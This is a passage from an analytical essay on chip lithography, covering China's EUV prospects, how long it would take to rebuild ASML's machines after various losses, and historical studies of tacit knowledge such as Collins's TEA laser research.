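Tom's Hardware reports that Lee Haiming, an executive at the Chinese state-owned chip maker Chongqing Xinlian Microelectronics, named using AI in manufacturing as one way to narrow China's lag of five to ten years in chips for cars and data centres. His expectation is about running chip factories, and it doesn't show that AI has helped anyone build a scanner.

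China may also have weaker AI to work with. Patel expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen, because American companies are adding computing capacity much faster and it is becoming harder to train Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. A secret lithography project would be unlikely to send its designs to an American company's servers, so it would depend on models it can run itself. But the gap would matter little to a decade-long project unless it grew to several years.

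AI could plausibly bring China's large-scale EUV production forward from the late 2030s to the early or middle 2030s, particularly if it improves simulation as much as it has improved programming. Fast design work alone would not be enough to reach production before 2030. China would have to build production machines, prove that they last and fit them into a working factory in about three years, and most of that work has to happen on real equipment. ASML needed nine years to get from delivering its first pre-production machine to large-scale production, and China had no publicly known machine at that first stage by late 2026.

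## What would have to be recovered if the machines had to be rebuilt?

If the world lost its lithography machines but kept the companies that make them, ASML could replace the EUV machines in well under a decade. If it lost most of the industry too, rebuilders would have to make several generations of machines one after another, because each generation helps supply the chips and instruments for the next. They would also lack skills that nobody had written down.

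| What disappears | What remains | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| All the machines | ASML, its suppliers, their people and designs | How many machines ASML can build in a year |
| ASML | Most of the parts, the installed machines | Integration, software and the light source |
| One sole supplier, such as Zeiss | Everything except one kind of part | Learning to make that part |
| Most of the industry, its people and tools | Books, patents, scrap machines, ordinary workshops | Several generations of machines in sequence |

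### Losing the machines but not their makers

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them High-NA, and 44 the year before, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Customers have 314 running, so replacing them at the 2025 rate would take

314 / 48 ≈ 6.5 years

The true figure would probably be lower, because output can grow. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. If EUV output grew at the same rate, from 48 machines a year to 62 and then 81, replacing all 314 would take four and a half years.

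Newer machines are also faster. If the average machine in use today exposes 160 wafers an hour, about 230 of the current model could do the same work, and ASML could build those in three and a half years. But ASML has no spare capacity. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that even ASML's planned expansion won't fully meet demand.

DUV machines would take longer to replace, and factories need them even for the most advanced chips, because many layers of those chips are coarser. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, including some with mercury lamps. About 250 of them were new, since ASML (2026) lists 27 of the lithography machines it sold that year as used. In 2012, about 3,750 DUV light sources from Cymer alone were in use. Replacing that many machines would take 15 years at ASML's 2025 rate, or 11 years at its 2024 rate of about 340 new machines.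 Production by Nikon and Canon would shorten this somewhat.

At first, ASML's suppliers would have to rely on the chips they had in stock, since no factory could print new ones. The first machines should therefore go to factories that make the cheap, older chips used in lithography machines.

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the vulnerability of chip factories, argues that if someone destroyed them all, people would have to make chips by hand in small quantities, even if research continued. That might be true for the first months, but a company that can ship about 300 new machines a year would soon make handmade chips unnecessary. The argument fits better if the equipment makers are gone too.

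### Losing ASML or one of its suppliers

If ASML disappeared, its suppliers could still make about 80 per cent of what goes into a machine. The missing parts would include the EUV light source and the wafer tables, which ASML makes through companies it owns. Anyone rebuilding the machines would also lack the control software, the error budgets and the procedures for bringing a new machine up to specification.

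Rebuilding the machines would be much harder if ASML's people disappeared too. If the company only went bankrupt, a new owner could hire its engineers and carry on. Without them, the closest guide is Trumpf's experience with the EUV laser. Trumpf needed about five years to take over the design and prepare a new generation for production, with help from ASML's architects. Rebuilding the whole machine without that help would probably take longer, even though rebuilders could examine hundreds of working examples and hire scanner engineers from Nikon and Canon.

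If ASML lost a sole supplier instead, the delay would depend on which one. Trumpf's laser has had a near substitute, the carbon dioxide laser with Mitsubishi Electric amplifiers that Gigaphoton used to drive its EUV source.

Zeiss would be much harder to replace. In ASML's annual report, Christophe Fouquet says delivering the first EXE:5200B that met its full specification took almost ten years of work, even though Zeiss already knew how to make EUV mirrors. A new mirror maker could copy a known design, but it would have to build the polishing and measuring equipment and train people to use it. Existing machines also depend on Zeiss for collectors, which wear out, and chip makers would run out of spares long before a new supplier was ready.

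### A simple model of the schedule

How long a rebuild takes depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. The following numbers are invented and describe a new organisation building an EUV machine.

| Task | Years (invented) |
|---|---|
| Mirrors | 10 |
| Light source | 8 |
| Control software | 6 |
| Stages | 4 |
| Integration | 3 |

If four teams work in parallel and integration starts when the slowest has finished, the project takes

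10 + 3 = 13 years

If each task has to wait for the one before, it takes

10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 31 years

Real projects fall in between. Suppose the last three of the ten years for mirrors are spent on durability tests, which need a working light source. The mirror makers then finish polishing after seven years, wait a year for the source, and test for three. With integration, the total is 14 years.

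In the fully parallel version, halving the time for the stages would save nothing. Halving the time for the mirrors would save only two years, because the light source would then be the slowest task. A long enough delay in any of the four tasks can hold up the whole machine. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four finish on time is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

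If most of the industry were lost, the rebuilders would have to develop one generation of machines after another. If a simple stepper took 5 years, a DUV scanner another 10 and the EUV machine 14 more, the total would be 29 years. Starting on the mirrors early would shorten this if the rebuilders had enough people.

### Which tools have to come first?

Rebuilders could recover basic precision without any surviving instruments. To make a flat surface, a mechanic can rub three plates against one another in pairs and remove the high spots. If one plate is slightly domed, the other two become hollow to match it, but two hollow plates don't fit each other. As long as the mechanic also turns the plates to remove any twist, all three pairs fit only when all three plates are flat.

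A good ruler is harder to make, but the builders would not have to recover a standard of length. The wavelength of a helium-neon laser's red light, 633 nm, depends on its neon atoms, so anyone who can build the laser has practically the same standard as GCA had.

Later machines need products of a more advanced industry:

| Machine | Measuring instruments and tools | Light | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
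| Contact aligner | Microscope, flat glass, fine screws | Mercury lamp | Almost none |
| First steppers | Laser interferometer, ground slides, tested lenses | Mercury lamp | A small computer made of simple chips |
| DUV scanner | Lens testing to a few nanometres, electron-beam machines for masks | Krypton or argon fluoride laser | Fast digital processors |
| Immersion scanner | Finely patterned plates for grid encoders | Argon fluoride laser | Multi-core processors, computer clusters for mask design |
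| EUV scanner | Mirror testing to a fraction of a nanometre, ion-beam polishing, precise coating machines | Carbon dioxide laser and tin | Chips that DUV machines can print |

The order of rebuilding also matters for masks. At ten seconds a cut, a pattern with a million shapes would take almost four months to cut out of plastic film by hand, and a single mistake could ruin it. A computer-controlled pattern generator solves the problem, but its computer needs chips already printed with simpler masks.

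Rebuilders could skip some generations. The American laboratories were completing the Engineering Test Stand, an EUV machine, in 2000, when the newest processors belonged to the 180 nm generation and immersion scanners didn't exist. Rebuilders therefore wouldn't need to make an immersion scanner before a laboratory EUV machine. A productive EUV machine needs faster servo loops and better mask software, and it is useful only in a factory whose etching and coating machines can handle equally fine patterns.

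A small industry would also have worse components. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes an account of one of the first electronic computers, whose builders found that expensive vacuum tubes sold as long-lasting often failed sooner than ordinary ones. The most reliable tubes were the ones factories made in the largest numbers. Rebuilders who needed only a few hundred of a particular amplifier or sensor would lose the reliability that came with large-scale production.

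In a draft on recovery from the collapse of civilisation, Luisa Rodriguez expects surviving equipment and knowledge to make a second industrialisation 3 to 90 times as fast as the first. That range is too wide to estimate when lithography would return, and Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. Recovery looks much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died.

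### How far could a small team get?

Sam Zeloof began making chips in his parents' garage in New Jersey while at school. In 2018 he made one with six transistors, and in 2021 one with 100. The later chip had 10 µm features, about the same size as those on Intel's first processor of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Zeloof printed the patterns by shining a modified video projector through a microscope. At Carnegie Mellon University, students in a project called Hacker Fab have built a similar projector-based stepper and published the design.

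Both efforts rely on a working chip industry. The projector contains a chip with hundreds of thousands of tiny moving mirrors, and Zeloof bought surplus wafers that a factory had already coated with some of the films he needed.

A small skilled team with a good machine shop could probably build something like the GCA 4800, which printed lines about eight times finer than Zeloof's. Most of the stage's parts were ordinary, the team could buy the laser interferometer, and any modern computer could replace GCA's.

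The lens is the main difficulty, and GCA couldn't make that either. A microscope objective can resolve 1 µm but covers a much smaller field than a lithography lens. If its sharp field is 1 mm square instead of 10 mm square, a 100 mm wafer needs about 7,900 exposures instead of 79. At 1.5 seconds each, one layer takes over three hours instead of two minutes, which is good enough for research but too slow for a factory.

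Below about 1 µm, a small team would soon need a purpose-built lens and much better overlay. ZNTC and its partner spent about four years on a 350 nm stepper. A DUV scanner is even harder because it needs special lasers and lens materials, as well as two stages that move in step. SMEE has sold hardly any 193 nm scanners in more than two decades.

### What documents leave out

One of the best-known studies of tacit knowledge is about a carbon dioxide laser related to the one in an EUV source. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days.

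The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, and later visited five in North America. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory.

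Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example of what the documents left out. People building a laser from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, kept the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

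Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. Another laboratory found that shape impossible to machine. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Rebuilders with a full set of scanner drawings would have the same trouble telling which tolerances matter.

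The study is small, and most of it took place within about two years of the laser's announcement, when even the inventors didn't fully understand it. Collins accepts that someone might build one from publications. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory phoned its authors before following it.

Know-how can take much longer to spread. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

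MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if nobody designed or built one for long enough, perhaps two generations. In their view, the skills would die with the designers, and their successors would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it.

The main evidence is how long it took other countries to copy the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that Soviet physicists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie, in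 *Knowing Machines*, adds the case of Iraq, which bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras but lacked skilled people.

These timings reflect more than lost skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed may have stressed human judgement partly because they opposed a test ban. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans.

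Something similar happened in lithography when Philips copied its own laboratory's stepper. The copy, the PAS 2000, worked only after the original researchers came to help.

Engineers should be able to relearn lithography faster than weapons design, because they can print a test wafer and measure it the same day, while weapons designers could rarely test. Software also preserves some of the skill, so rebuilders who had the code would not have to relearn every correction that operators once made by hand.

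A scanner is also harder to rebuild than a bomb because it has to work for years, not just once, and so needs long trials. ASML reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025, before the machines entered volume production.

### Why a second build could be easier

Rebuilders would know that the machine can work and roughly how. MacKenzie notes that the early Soviet atomic bomb programme could concentrate on plutonium, rather than develop uranium production equally fast, because the Americans had shown that plutonium worked. Builders of a new EUV machine could likewise start with tin droplets and molybdenum-silicon mirrors.

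Published papers and patents would help with the design. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to use it, but companies can keep later improvements secret. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that an article proves its authors have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Surviving machines would help more, because rebuilders could use them as well as study them. According to Hofman, more than 90 per cent of the PAS 5500s ASML had built were still in use in 2021, some as the core of a rebuilt machine. One was a 25-year-old stepper whose resolution ASML had improved from 350 nm to 280 nm. ASML's *Refurbished systems* describes how technicians take such a machine apart, repair and test each module, then reassemble the machine to meet its original specifications. People who learned to do this could keep old factories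 running and would gain some of the skills needed to build new machines.

Multipatterning could replace some of what EUV does. Splitting a layer between two immersion exposures can halve the distance between lines, and TSMC was producing 7 nm chips this way in 2018. But every extra exposure takes scanner time and adds etching and coating steps. At 295 wafers an hour, the 34 immersion exposures ASML estimates for a 7 nm chip take 6.9 minutes per wafer, compared with 3.4 minutes for nine EUV exposures at 160 wafers an hour.

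Replacing the 314 EUV machines in use would therefore take about 640 extra immersion scanners. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, so building them would take about five years at that rate. Chipmakers could immediately make some advanced chips by multipatterning on the immersion scanners they already have, but restoring full volume this way wouldn't be much faster than rebuilding the EUV machines.
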